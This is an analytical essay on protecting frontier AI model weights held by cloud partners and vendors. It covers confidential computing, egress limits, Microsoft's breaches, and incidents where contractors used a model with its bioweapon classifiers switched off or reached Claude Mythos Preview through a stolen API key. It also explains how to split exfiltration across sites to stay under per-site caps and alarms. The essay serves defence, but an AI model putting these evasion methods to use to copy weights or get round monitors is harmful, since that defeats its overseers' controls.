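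Cloud staff do not fit either label well. A developer protects itself against its own employees by vetting them, monitoring what they do on its systems and dismissing them if necessary, but it cannot do any of this directly to a cloud provider's technicians. It protects itself against outsiders with locks, guards and network boundaries, but in a rented building the provider runs those too. A security policy would be clearer if it listed cloud staff as a separate group and specified whether its measures are meant to stop a rogue technician or the whole company. The provider has a strong reason to help against a rogue technician, because a theft would embarrass it in front of all its customers. If the provider itself is the thief, the background checks and entry rules it administers offer no protection, and the developer needs barriers that the provider cannot remove.

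### Later versions left the question open

Habryka preferred that Anthropic openly exempt the major cloud companies. Otherwise, he suggested that it replace the word "insider" or at least define it clearly. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification in the next version.

The next version of the policy, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite that dropped the ASL-3 standard. The disputed exclusion reappeared that month in an appendix to Anthropic's risk report. The appendix kept corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out of scope, and it used the same definition of insiders, based on access to systems that process weights. Anthropic did not say whether a cloud partner's staff could be insiders, so it adopted none of the three repairs.

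The appendix also describes ten security controls, some of which appeared in Anthropic's 2024 plans. The others include allowing only approved devices managed by Anthropic to log in to systems that contain weights, and requiring privileged cloud accounts to reauthenticate every hour. A technician who takes memory out of a running server would bypass most of the ten controls.

Anthropic can no longer answer Habryka's charge by arguing that the promise did not strictly bind it. It could have argued this for Claude Opus 4, the first model to get ASL-3 protections, in May 2025, because it called them a precaution and had not determined that the model required them. But in February 2026 it classed Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both sold through all three cloud companies, as strong enough to require the protections.

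In its recommendations for AI that can automate research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) proposes that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. A developer could then stop counting Google and Microsoft as potential attackers. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since a regulated rival would have to handle a stolen model safely. But it offers no protection against commercial theft, and no such regime exists yet.

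Anthropic's August 2026 risk report excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic acknowledged that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. This is hard to reconcile with Clinton's assurance that cloud environments are no different. Both can be true if Anthropic applies the same controls everywhere but the providers' own security differs, though the sites would then not be equally resistant to attack. Anthropic also withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

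Habryka's charge would be harder to bring today, because Anthropic has given up the old pass-or-fail standard.

### Landlord, investor and rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell their own AI models, and each has invested in Anthropic. Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024, to be paid in stages, and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion on the day Habryka published his post. These companies gain when Anthropic does well, but also when their own models catch up.

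A cloud provider's investment in a developer deters it from stealing the developer's weights. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from its stake in Anthropic, much of which it could lose if the weights got out. Amazon also earns money from Anthropic as a cloud customer, and would lose other customers if they learned that it steals from them.

Habryka estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of such a theft. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 per cent. A year without a known attempt would be little evidence against the 6 per cent estimate, since an event that unlikely usually doesn't happen and a successful theft might well stay secret.

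He also sketched a case in which theft could look profitable. Suppose 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights made that ten percentage points more likely, and the chance of detection was 10 per cent. The theft would then be worth 3 per cent of the company's value, and would be profitable only if detection cost less than 30 per cent of it. Habryka's precedent for a large company taking such a gamble was Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests and lost about a third of its share value within days of the scandal breaking. So the gamble roughly breaks even on assumptions chosen to make it attractive, without counting the risk of prison for executives. That seems to support Karnofsky's doubts for now, though the result would change if more of a company's value came to depend on its models.

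In two milder cases, a host company's employees used their access to customers' information for the company's own ends, though neither case involved a cloud customer's weights. In 2012 Microsoft's investigators, with approval from its lawyers, read a blogger's private Hotmail account to find out which employee had leaked Windows software. When this came out in 2014, Microsoft promised to refer such cases to the police. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers on its marketplace to develop competing products, which Amazon said was against its rules. Two years later Amazon promised the European Commission that it would not use sellers' private data to compete with them.

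A cloud provider that competes with a developer can also learn a lot about it without accessing the weights, and a security standard for weights would not prevent this. The provider knows how many chips the developer rents and can probably tell when a large training run starts. US Federal Trade Commission staff warned in January 2025 that AI partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack.

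### Who has permission to hold the weights

Contracts differ in whether they give a cloud provider access to a developer's weights. *Anthropic's Antitrust Advantage*, published by The Information in early 2024, reported that Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 and could recreate much of OpenAI's software, while Google and Amazon did not get access to Anthropic's weights as investors. The report relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the agreements.

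Under the agreement it announced with OpenAI in October 2025, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end by 2030 at the latest, but the agreement expressly excludes model weights from that category, so the 2032 date appears to apply to them. The agreement also allows Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most work) alone or with other partners. OpenAI therefore appears to have licensed its weights for years to a direct competitor.

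Amazon and Google have published no comparable right to Anthropic's weights. However, a contract that gives a cloud provider no access to the weights can still leave it with a great deal of practical control over them. Amazon explains in its documentation for Bedrock, the service through which it sells other companies' models, that it copies each developer's model software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer cannot get into these accounts, even though they hold its own model. Amazon does this to keep customers' prompts away from the developer, which customers want.

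Karnofsky's definition therefore gives odd results when applied across the industry. A Microsoft engineer whom the company authorises to work with OpenAI's weights would be an insider to OpenAI, but he would be an outsider to Anthropic even if he also serviced machines running Claude. Because the definition depends on permission, anyone applying it has to check each contract, and most of the contracts aren't public.

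### Microsoft's security record

Habryka added in a postscript that, as he understood it, Microsoft's data centres were generally known to be much less secure than Amazon's or Google's, but he said he was really not confident of this. There is serious public criticism of Microsoft's security, although it concerns passwords, keys and remote maintenance more than physical security.

In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that studied major security incidents, criticised Microsoft over a breach of its email service. In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a Chinese hacking group, had read email belonging to more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital passes that let people into their mailboxes. Microsoft should have retired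 the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and had no automatic system for doing so.

The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The board also faulted Microsoft for failing to detect that a laptop from a newly acquired company was compromised before letting it connect to the corporate network in 2021. This is a small example of the risk of adding a new site whose security is below the company's existing standard.

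The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the 2023 intrusion, with the help of detailed activity logs for which it paid extra. Microsoft never established how the group had got the key. A developer in the State Department's position might not learn that someone had copied its weights unless its contract entitled it to detailed logs, and even then it might never find out how they were copied.

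In November 2023, while the board's inquiry was under way, a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, began another intrusion. The hackers tried common passwords against many accounts until they got into an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication. The account was connected to an old test application with high-level privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems. The hackers used those privileges to read the email of senior executives, security staff and legal staff.

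A foreign intelligence service used a forgotten test account to gain access to the email of the people in charge of Microsoft's security. Microsoft noticed the intrusion on 12 January 2024. In March it disclosed that the hackers had used what they found to reach some of its source code and internal systems, and were trying to exploit passwords and keys that customers had shared with it by email. It had found no evidence of a break-in to the systems it hosts for customers.

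Microsoft expanded its company-wide Secure Future Initiative and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It moved its signing keys into specialised hardware and automated their replacement, closed millions of unused accounts for customer organisations, and gave customers more of the detailed logs at no extra charge. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. The key and the test account might well not work for an attacker today, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the culture has changed.

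These cases suggest that a cloud partner is more likely to have a developer's weights stolen from it than to steal them. State hackers got into Microsoft twice without any help from its executives. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections don't cover attacks by states that target the company specifically, so they wouldn't cover a similar attack on a cloud partner to get Claude's weights, however "insider" is defined.

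### Engineers in China

In a third Microsoft case, ProPublica reported in July 2025 that the company had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Pentagon rules restrict who may handle sensitive data, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances. An engineer in China would describe the work, and the escort would enter the commands.

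Many escorts could not judge what they were typing. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience, and one job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour. One escort told ProPublica they trusted that the engineers' work wasn't malicious but couldn't really tell. Microsoft said its arrangements met government requirements and its staff abroad had no direct access to customers' data. ProPublica did not show that anyone had abused the scheme, and could not establish whether other cloud companies had similar schemes.

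The escorts technically satisfied the rule because a cleared American sat at the keyboard, but they did little to stop a malicious engineer who could disguise a harmful command as routine maintenance. A developer that copies its own staffing rules into a cloud contract runs the same risk, since the partner may satisfy them in a way the developer did not foresee.

Within days of the report, Microsoft said that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department ended the practice in August 2025, sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit. In December 2025, Congress passed a ban that covers people in China and several other countries. These measures protect the Pentagon's systems, so a developer that keeps its weights on ordinary commercial cloud servers gets the same restriction only if it negotiates one.

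## Can hardware protect weights on machines the developer does not own?

A developer that rents machines cannot vet the technicians who service them. Microsoft's digital escorts showed that a staffing rule can also fail even when the partner follows it. Confidential computing instead uses hardware to stop a machine's owner from reading what runs on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell some form of it. It helps most against a technician working at a keyboard and least against one who can open the machine and work on its hardware. Its strength also depends on who made the chip.

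### Why weights are exposed while a model runs

Weights are at rest when they sit on a drive, in transit when they move between machines, and in use when a chip calculates with them. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It works well for weights at rest and in transit, so a thief who pulls out a drive or taps a cable can't read them.

Ordinary encryption can't protect weights while a model is running, because the chip has to multiply by the unencrypted numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, rules out homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, because it is not yet fast enough for large models. A readable copy of the weights therefore has to stay in memory for as long as the model runs, which for a popular model means day and night at every site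 that serves it. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read that memory.

Confidential computing runs the calculation in an enclave, an isolated part of the machine. The processor blocks all other software, including the operating system, from the enclave's memory. It also disables the debugging tools used to inspect running programs. It can produce a remote attestation, a signed report of what the enclave is running.

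### How the key reaches the chip

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the cloud company stores the weights but never gets the key. Slightly simplified, a deployment goes like this:

1. *The developer encrypts the weights.* The encrypted file can go into ordinary cloud storage. The key stays in a key service, a program that guards keys and releases them only under set rules.
2. *The chip measures its software.* As the machine starts, its security hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. Changing one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
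3. *The enclave sends an attestation.* The report contains the fingerprints and a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this enclave can open. The hardware signs the report.
4. *The key service checks the report.* It verifies that the signature comes from genuine hardware and compares the fingerprints with those the developer has approved.
5. *The key service releases the key.* It encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's temporary key and sends it over.
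6. *The enclave decrypts the weights.* They are now readable, but only inside the protected boundary.

If a technician alters the program to also write the weights to a spare drive, the program's fingerprint no longer matches. The key service then does not release the key, and the technician has only an encrypted file.

An attestation identifies the program but is not evidence that the program is secure. If the approved version has a flaw that leaks weights, the key service will still release the key to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the developer and the cloud company to be able to read the source code. They also want each to build the program separately and compare the results, since a company that builds it alone could secretly add code. The developer must also withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws. Otherwise an attacker could start one of those, pass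 the check and exploit the flaw.

The protection depends largely on where the key service runs. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, and many developers would use it by default. But the provider then "essentially has access to it", as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put it, which defeats the purpose if the developer is trying to protect the weights from the provider. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could also rewrite the rules for releasing the key. If the developer runs the service on its own machine elsewhere, it doesn't have to rely on the provider to manage the key, but it must build and defend the service and connect it to the cloud over an outside network. The last option is to run the service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. RAND in effect requires this for SL4 and SL5, although some current enclaves have no permanent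 storage for a key.

A developer with several cloud partners could also use its own key service to apply the same rules in every rented building and log every key release in one place. But an outage of that service would stop new servers from starting anywhere. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights.

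### What AWS promises and what NCC Group checked

The best-documented system belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Its Nitro servers, introduced in 2017, have separate cards that handle networking, storage and management, which leaves the main processor and memory to the customer. A deliberately small program, the hypervisor, divides the machine between customers. According to AWS, nobody, including operators "with the highest privileges", can log in to these servers or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff must use a short list of logged commands, none of which can reach customers' data. AWS (2026) adds in conference slides that it has written the restriction into its service terms.

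AWS hired the security firm NCC Group in late 2022 to review these claims. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) reports the results. The reviewers considered what operators, Nitro's own developers and other employees could do, and upheld all seven of AWS's claims. They found no way for staff to log in to the servers and no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. They thought a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

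*AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, by AWS vice-president Liguori, presents NCC's findings as confirmation of AWS's promises. Its title overstates those findings. NCC's reviewers, Redford and Kuan, relied on interviews with AWS engineers and on documents, some of which they could read only on an AWS system. They did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that AWS had built what it described. Their review did not cover the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, the software on those cards, or physical security.

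This is decent evidence that AWS designed Nitro without a back door for its staff. It is little evidence about whether the finished system has faults, and no evidence about what an executive could do by sending people into the building. Redford and Kuan also gave some weight to incentives, since AWS has no business reason to let employees see customers' data. That holds for a hospital's records, but less obviously for the weights of a rival's model, which was the case that worried Habryka.

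AWS has since done some of the work that NCC left out. It has written mathematical proofs about a new component that isolates customers from one another. The proofs cover the code that starts, runs and shuts down customers' virtual machines, though AWS notes that the proofs assume the hardware is correct.

Nitro keeps out Amazon's operators but not the customer's. An Anthropic engineer with the right password could still log in to an Anthropic server unless the company sets up the machine to exclude its own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to do this.

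The other gap is that AWS's promise about Nitro would not, by itself, keep Amazon's Bedrock team away from the weights. That team owns the accounts that hold Claude on Bedrock, so it is the "customer" in Nitro's terms. AWS says that Mantle, a newer engine for Bedrock, also excludes operators, but NCC's 2023 review did not cover that separate promise.

### Three chips, three boundaries

Large models run on accelerators, chips built for the multiplications that AI needs. Accelerators are physically separate from the main processor, so an enclave on the processor alone can't protect the weights, because they have to leave the enclave to reach the accelerator.

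Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The accelerator can have its own enclave, which receives encrypted weights and decrypts them internally. Or the designer can treat an ordinary accelerator as an extension of the processor's enclave and allow only that enclave to communicate with it. They warn that the second approach is "not airtight", because the weights travel unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator.

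Nvidia took the first approach with its H100 chip and extended it in the Blackwell generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection for the weights in the main processor, in the accelerator's memory and on the connections between them. The accelerator releases the keys for a session only after the attestation has passed. Blackwell also encrypts the links between accelerators, which the 2025 design paper had left out of its scope. The encryption matters for frontier models because a two-terabyte model needs at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so pieces of the calculation constantly cross those links.

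The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) ranks Nvidia's system as the most mature for AI. But renting it means trusting more than one company, because Microsoft's and Google's confidential machines combine a chip maker's hardware with the cloud company's systems, and a fault in either could expose the weights.

Amazon's Trainium chips depend on Nitro. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that no employee can access data that customers send to a Trainium or Nvidia accelerator. AWS still makes that claim, but it concerns the server around the chip more than the chip itself, and none of the seven statements that NCC reviewed mentions accelerators.

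In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, for features on people's phones. Google says that it seals the system so that not even its own staff can see users' data. That protection is for users' data on a service Google runs with its own models, and an outside developer who rents TPUs may not get the same protection for its weights.

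Anthropic runs Claude on all three kinds of chip.

| Hardware | What the vendor says it protects | Whose word the developer relies on | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro servers | Customers' memory and encrypted storage, against AWS staff | AWS, with NCC's review of the design | Guarding the building; maintaining the Nitro software |
| Nvidia accelerators in confidential mode | Weights in the processor, the accelerator and the links between chips | Nvidia, and Intel or AMD for the main processor | Guarding the building; installing and servicing the machines |
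| Amazon's Trainium | Data sent to the chip, against AWS staff | AWS | The same as for Nitro, and making the chip |
| Google's TPUs | Users' data in Private AI Compute, against Google staff; for a tenant's weights, whatever the contract provides | Google | Guarding the building; making the chip and the software around it |

The third column is the most important one for uniformity. With Nvidia's chips, the company that signs the attestation doesn't own the machine, so a developer has some evidence about the machine that doesn't come from its owner. With Trainium and TPUs, one company makes the chip, owns the building and vouches for both. That is fine if the developer is worried about a rogue technician, but if it is worried about the company itself, the evidence comes from the party it doesn't trust.

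The differences also create engineering work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that no common standard exists for checking attestations from different makers' hardware. A developer with three kinds of chip needs a key service that can read each maker's attestations, plus a list of approved software for each kind. When someone finds a flaw in one kind, the developer must decide whether to stop serving the model there until the maker fixes it, even though demand for popular models leaves little spare capacity elsewhere. By RAND's logic, the worst-protected copy sets the level of security, so strong protection on Nvidia's chips can't make up for weaker protection on the other two.

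### The person holding the machine

The main weakness of all these systems is physical access. In the autumn of 2025, several university teams published physical attacks that used inexpensive equipment against the confidential computing features of Intel's and AMD's server processors. One team reported that its attack also affected Nvidia's protected accelerators. The makers usually respond that such attacks fall outside their threat model, the list of attacks a product is supposed to withstand.

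That is a defensible position for a chip maker, since most customers' data isn't worth breaking in to steal. The industry body for confidential computing, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to ensure that reading an enclave is "not an economically or logically viable attack". But viability depends on the data's value, and an attack that wouldn't be worthwhile for a shop's customer records could easily be worthwhile for a frontier model's weights.

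Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks that a developer inherits from the hardware and cannot eliminate through its own design. AWS claims slightly more protection against these attacks than the processor makers do. It says that Nitro's security chip protects against them, and AWS also offers memory encryption on many of its machines as an extra defence. NCC did not test either the chip's physical protection or the memory encryption.

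Habryka's last premise, that a competent team with physical access to the machine could extract the weights, therefore looks more plausible after 2025 than vendors' marketing suggests. Even so, confidential computing would greatly reduce the number of people, insiders or outsiders, who could steal the weights. Anyone with high enough privileges could otherwise read them remotely, even from another country, but an attacker would now have to go to the right machine, tamper with it and avoid notice. Guards and cameras can catch such an attacker, unless the facility's owner is behind the attempt.

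### Slowing the copy down

An egress limit is designed for the case where an intruder has already reached the weights, and it relies on their large size to delay the theft.

If a site can send out at most five megabytes a second, a two-terabyte file takes 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days, to leave. That gives a security team time to notice and cut the connection. The service can still run under this cap because text uses little data. At 200 bytes a second per conversation, which is faster than anyone can read, five megabytes a second would carry about 25,000 conversations at once, though images and technical overhead would lower that number.

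If the developer keeps copies at four sites, each with the same cap, an intruder with access to all of them can take a different quarter of the file from each. The time needed falls to about 28 hours, and no site exceeds its cap. If the intruder first shrinks the weights to half a byte each, as RAND advises developers to assume, the theft could take about seven hours.

Adding sites therefore weakens the limit unless the developer lowers the cap at each one. To get back to 4.6 days, the developer would have to cap each of the four sites at 1.25 megabytes a second.

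The alarms have the same problem. A patient intruder might take only 100 kilobytes a second from each of the four sites, a fiftieth of the cap, and finish in about 58 days. At any one site, that could look like slightly heavier traffic than usual. The developer has a much better chance of spotting the theft by adding up the traffic from every site and comparing it with what customers requested. A developer with three cloud partners would have to collect network records from three companies, in three formats, quickly enough to act on them.

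Egress limits also need exceptions, because the developer has to send new models to its data centres, and at five megabytes a second each delivery would take most of a week. The developer will want a faster approved route for encrypted weights, and that route becomes the obvious target for attackers. A network cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the developer needs encryption at rest as well. If an intruder gets hold of the key, the cap still slows theft over the network.

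Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the company's egress limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. To set any limit, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it reported as a benefit largely separate from preventing theft. It expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights out before someone noticed, so they evidently were not that low in May 2025. Anthropic did not publish the cap. It was also still working to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls, and thought it might one day have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

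Anthropic wrote in the same document that partners must implement "equivalent security controls". Its examples include multi-factor login, code review by several people, insider-threat protections and audit logs, but not egress limits or confidential computing. The list isn't exhaustive, so partners may have both. Still, one would expect these two controls near the top, because they would do the most to protect weights in somebody else's building.

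### What is missing for SL4 and SL5

Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are building confidential computing into OpenAI's service on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS. The experts they consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among all priorities for AI security, but it did not make their list of the ten most cost-effective.

Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. Managing keys for thousands of machines is complicated. An enclave that hides the weights from thieves also hides them from engineers, who lose their usual tools for diagnosing slow service and detecting intruders. Most of the effort has gone into serving finished models, and less into training clusters, which hold the same weights along with the methods that produced them.

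RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 wherever it is available, on three conditions: the code must be audited and signed in advance, the keys must be generated inside the enclave and never leave it, and the enclave must resist physical attack. A determined developer could meet the first condition today and perhaps the second, but the attacks of 2025 suggest that no one can yet rely on enclaves to resist physical attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that at SL4 and SL5 a developer may want to seal the weights from the start of training, so that not even its own researchers can read them.

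Gekker and colleagues think enclaves on general-purpose chips are the wrong foundation for defending against the most capable attackers, because enclaves depend on dozens of components and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. They propose a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights, do all the calculation itself, accept only a few commands and have no operating system to attack. Firms working on tamper resistance against state attackers estimate that this technology needs another 18 months to four years of development, and the complete module is probably several years away.

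The buildings are also a problem. Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year government programme, starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-scale, government-owned data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

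These estimates come from a small group of people. Nevo is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, and three of its other authors work for Irregular, the new name of Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI developers. They disclose this, and their technical points don't depend on it, but the agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than it seems. None of the figures covers the cost of upgrading the rented data centres that developers use now.

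In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The SL5 Task Force wanted developers to have the option of SL5 by about May 2028. Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could keep serving a model to users at SL5. If they couldn't, they would have to choose between protecting a model at that level and selling it.

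## What have security failures at data and software vendors shown?

Sealed chips and egress limits protect machines that hold weights, but most of the publicly known security failures at AI developers' vendors happened at firms that hire people to talk to models, at a firm that counts website visits, and in the software that such firms install. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to compare. Nobody has reported a theft of weights in any of them, but in some of them outsiders were able to use an unreleased model or obtained details of how developers train their models or customers' names and addresses.

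### Eleven months without a filter

Data-labelling workers chat with models and judge the answers on human-feedback platforms. Vendors recruit the workers and the developer supplies the model.

In May 2025, as part of its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic began running blocking classifiers with its most capable models. These are separate AI programs that read a conversation as it happens and cut it off if it seems to help with a biological weapon. They didn't run on the human-feedback platforms until April 2026, which is the largest gap in safeguards at vendors that any developer has documented. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that about 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and produced around 133 million exchanges.

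The cause was a flag, a setting that controls how the system treats a request, which Anthropic meant only for internal use. Such a flag is useful because a developer's own staff can't test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology if a filter keeps interrupting them. But the vendors' traffic carried the flag too. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have stopped, so nobody reviewing that record could have noticed anything wrong.

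Habryka and Karnofsky had argued over whether a partner's staff count as insiders. Anthropic's systems were already treating tens of thousands of vendors' workers on these platforms as insiders. Anthropic left vetting to the vendors, many of which, it admitted, "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its category for known chemical and biological weapons, where the threat actors of concern are individuals and small groups with limited resources. The vast majority of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with a model, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a dangerous person could probably have found a job at one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming, where people try to get harmful answers out of a model.

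In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections. The company evidently believed it knew who was exempt, but vendors' workers accidentally had the same exemption while the report was being written.

The model the workers used still had some safeguards. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and that training presumably still worked for most such requests. The classifiers exist because people keep finding ways around that training.

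### How good was Anthropic's review?

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could still check for misuse. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who worked on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations involved knowledge that could be used for good or harm.

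Setting aside most of the red-teaming transcripts is the weakest step. Anthropic thought a dangerous person could have got in through a red-teaming job, and that person's questions would have looked much like everyone else's. If five of the 378 transcripts had come from someone with real intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Even reading one of the five might not have helped much, because red-teamers are paid to sound malicious.

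Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. As ai.rud.is summarises the reasoning, someone would need weeks of sustained help to get much closer to a biological weapon. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this because a person stuck on one step may need only one answer. A worker could also return to a subject over several short conversations whenever the platform allowed it, and the figures work out at about 2,660 exchanges per worker, or eight a day for eleven months.

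Still, Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, since very few people want to build such weapons and the search found nothing alarming. But the company overlooked 133 million exchanges for eleven months, and it reasonably draws the more worrying inference that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic also corrected its February assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had rated that risk "very low but not negligible" and now says it was "low" at the time. As thezvi points out, the company's ratings have no strict definitions, so the new wording is little guide to how much higher the risk was. Anthropic explained that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company had assessed the safeguards on other routes but left out this one, which 50,000 people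 used.

When Anthropic stopped promising to protect weights from sophisticated insiders in May 2025, it argued that jailbreaks were a greater concern than theft. That same month, large numbers of people began to get a partly unguarded model without jailbreaking or stealing one.

### Who got into Claude Mythos Preview?

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic was restricting access to selected companies and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, because the model is unusually good at finding security flaws.

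One member of the group did contract work for a vendor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's models. According to Bloomberg's source, the group guessed the new model's online location from Anthropic's naming pattern for earlier models, which had leaked in a breach at Mercor, a data vendor. The source said the group was curious about new models and had not used this one for hacking. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and said it had no evidence that the access had gone further.

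The August risk report gives a similar account, with different details. The Next Web reports that, after an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic found that a handful of contractors at its labelling vendors had used a software flaw to get an API key, a code that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a model. According to ai.rud.is, the flaw was in a data-collection platform. The contractors used the key on models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biological content. They did not take any weights, reach customer data or get into Anthropic's core networks.

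These are probably two accounts of one event. Both involve Mythos Preview, a contractor and a vendor's environment, and both came to light in April through someone outside Anthropic. The dates also fit, since 7 April and 21 April are exactly two weeks apart. The longer period of several weeks would then include the time when the key already worked but could not yet access Mythos Preview.

The accounts differ mainly on the method. Bloomberg described a good guess combined with one contractor's existing access, whereas Anthropic described a flaw, a key and several contractors. Both could be true, since sending requests requires both an address and a key that the address will accept. But neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects the contractors' key with Bloomberg's forum group, so there may have been two separate intrusions at about the same time.

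The missing classifiers are a separate incident, which Anthropic reports in its own section, but the two incidents overlapped. The contractors reached Mythos Preview through platforms where the classifiers were already off, so one failure made the other worse. Anthropic dealt with both in April and may have found the missing classifiers while investigating the key.

Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. But it learned about the access only after several weeks, through a tip from outside. An outsider with worse intentions than Bloomberg's group would have had no reason to show anyone what they had found.

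Of the harms a few contractors could do in two weeks, thezvi would worry most about distillation, and thinks it unlikely that anyone used the model for biological weapons. Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement. With a key, a simple program could collect that many in two weeks at 30 an hour. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. That review is better evidence here than in the classifier case because few people were involved.

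### How one package exposed several developers

Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The company was three years old and worth $10 billion at the time, and its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

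In March 2026, attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same format. They got in by first compromising a security scanner that LiteLLM's makers used. The malicious versions were available for only a few hours, but many companies install updates automatically. The attackers did not have to target Mercor, which said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

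A compromise that began with a weakness in a scanner spread to a library, then to a vendor, and then affected three rival developers. None of the three could have prevented it by reviewing its own software. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic planned to scan every package entering its systems, admit only secure ones, and require a record of where each had come from. These controls are sensible, and the record of origin might have caught the poisoned versions, but they apply only to the software Anthropic installs, not to what Mercor installs on its own servers.

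A flow-down clause could oblige a vendor to check packages in the same way, but this would probably have helped less than it sounds. A scanner that looks for publicly known problems can't detect a package poisoned an hour earlier, and this attack began with a scanner. A simpler rule, such as waiting a few days before installing any non-urgent update, would have kept Mercor out of the attack.

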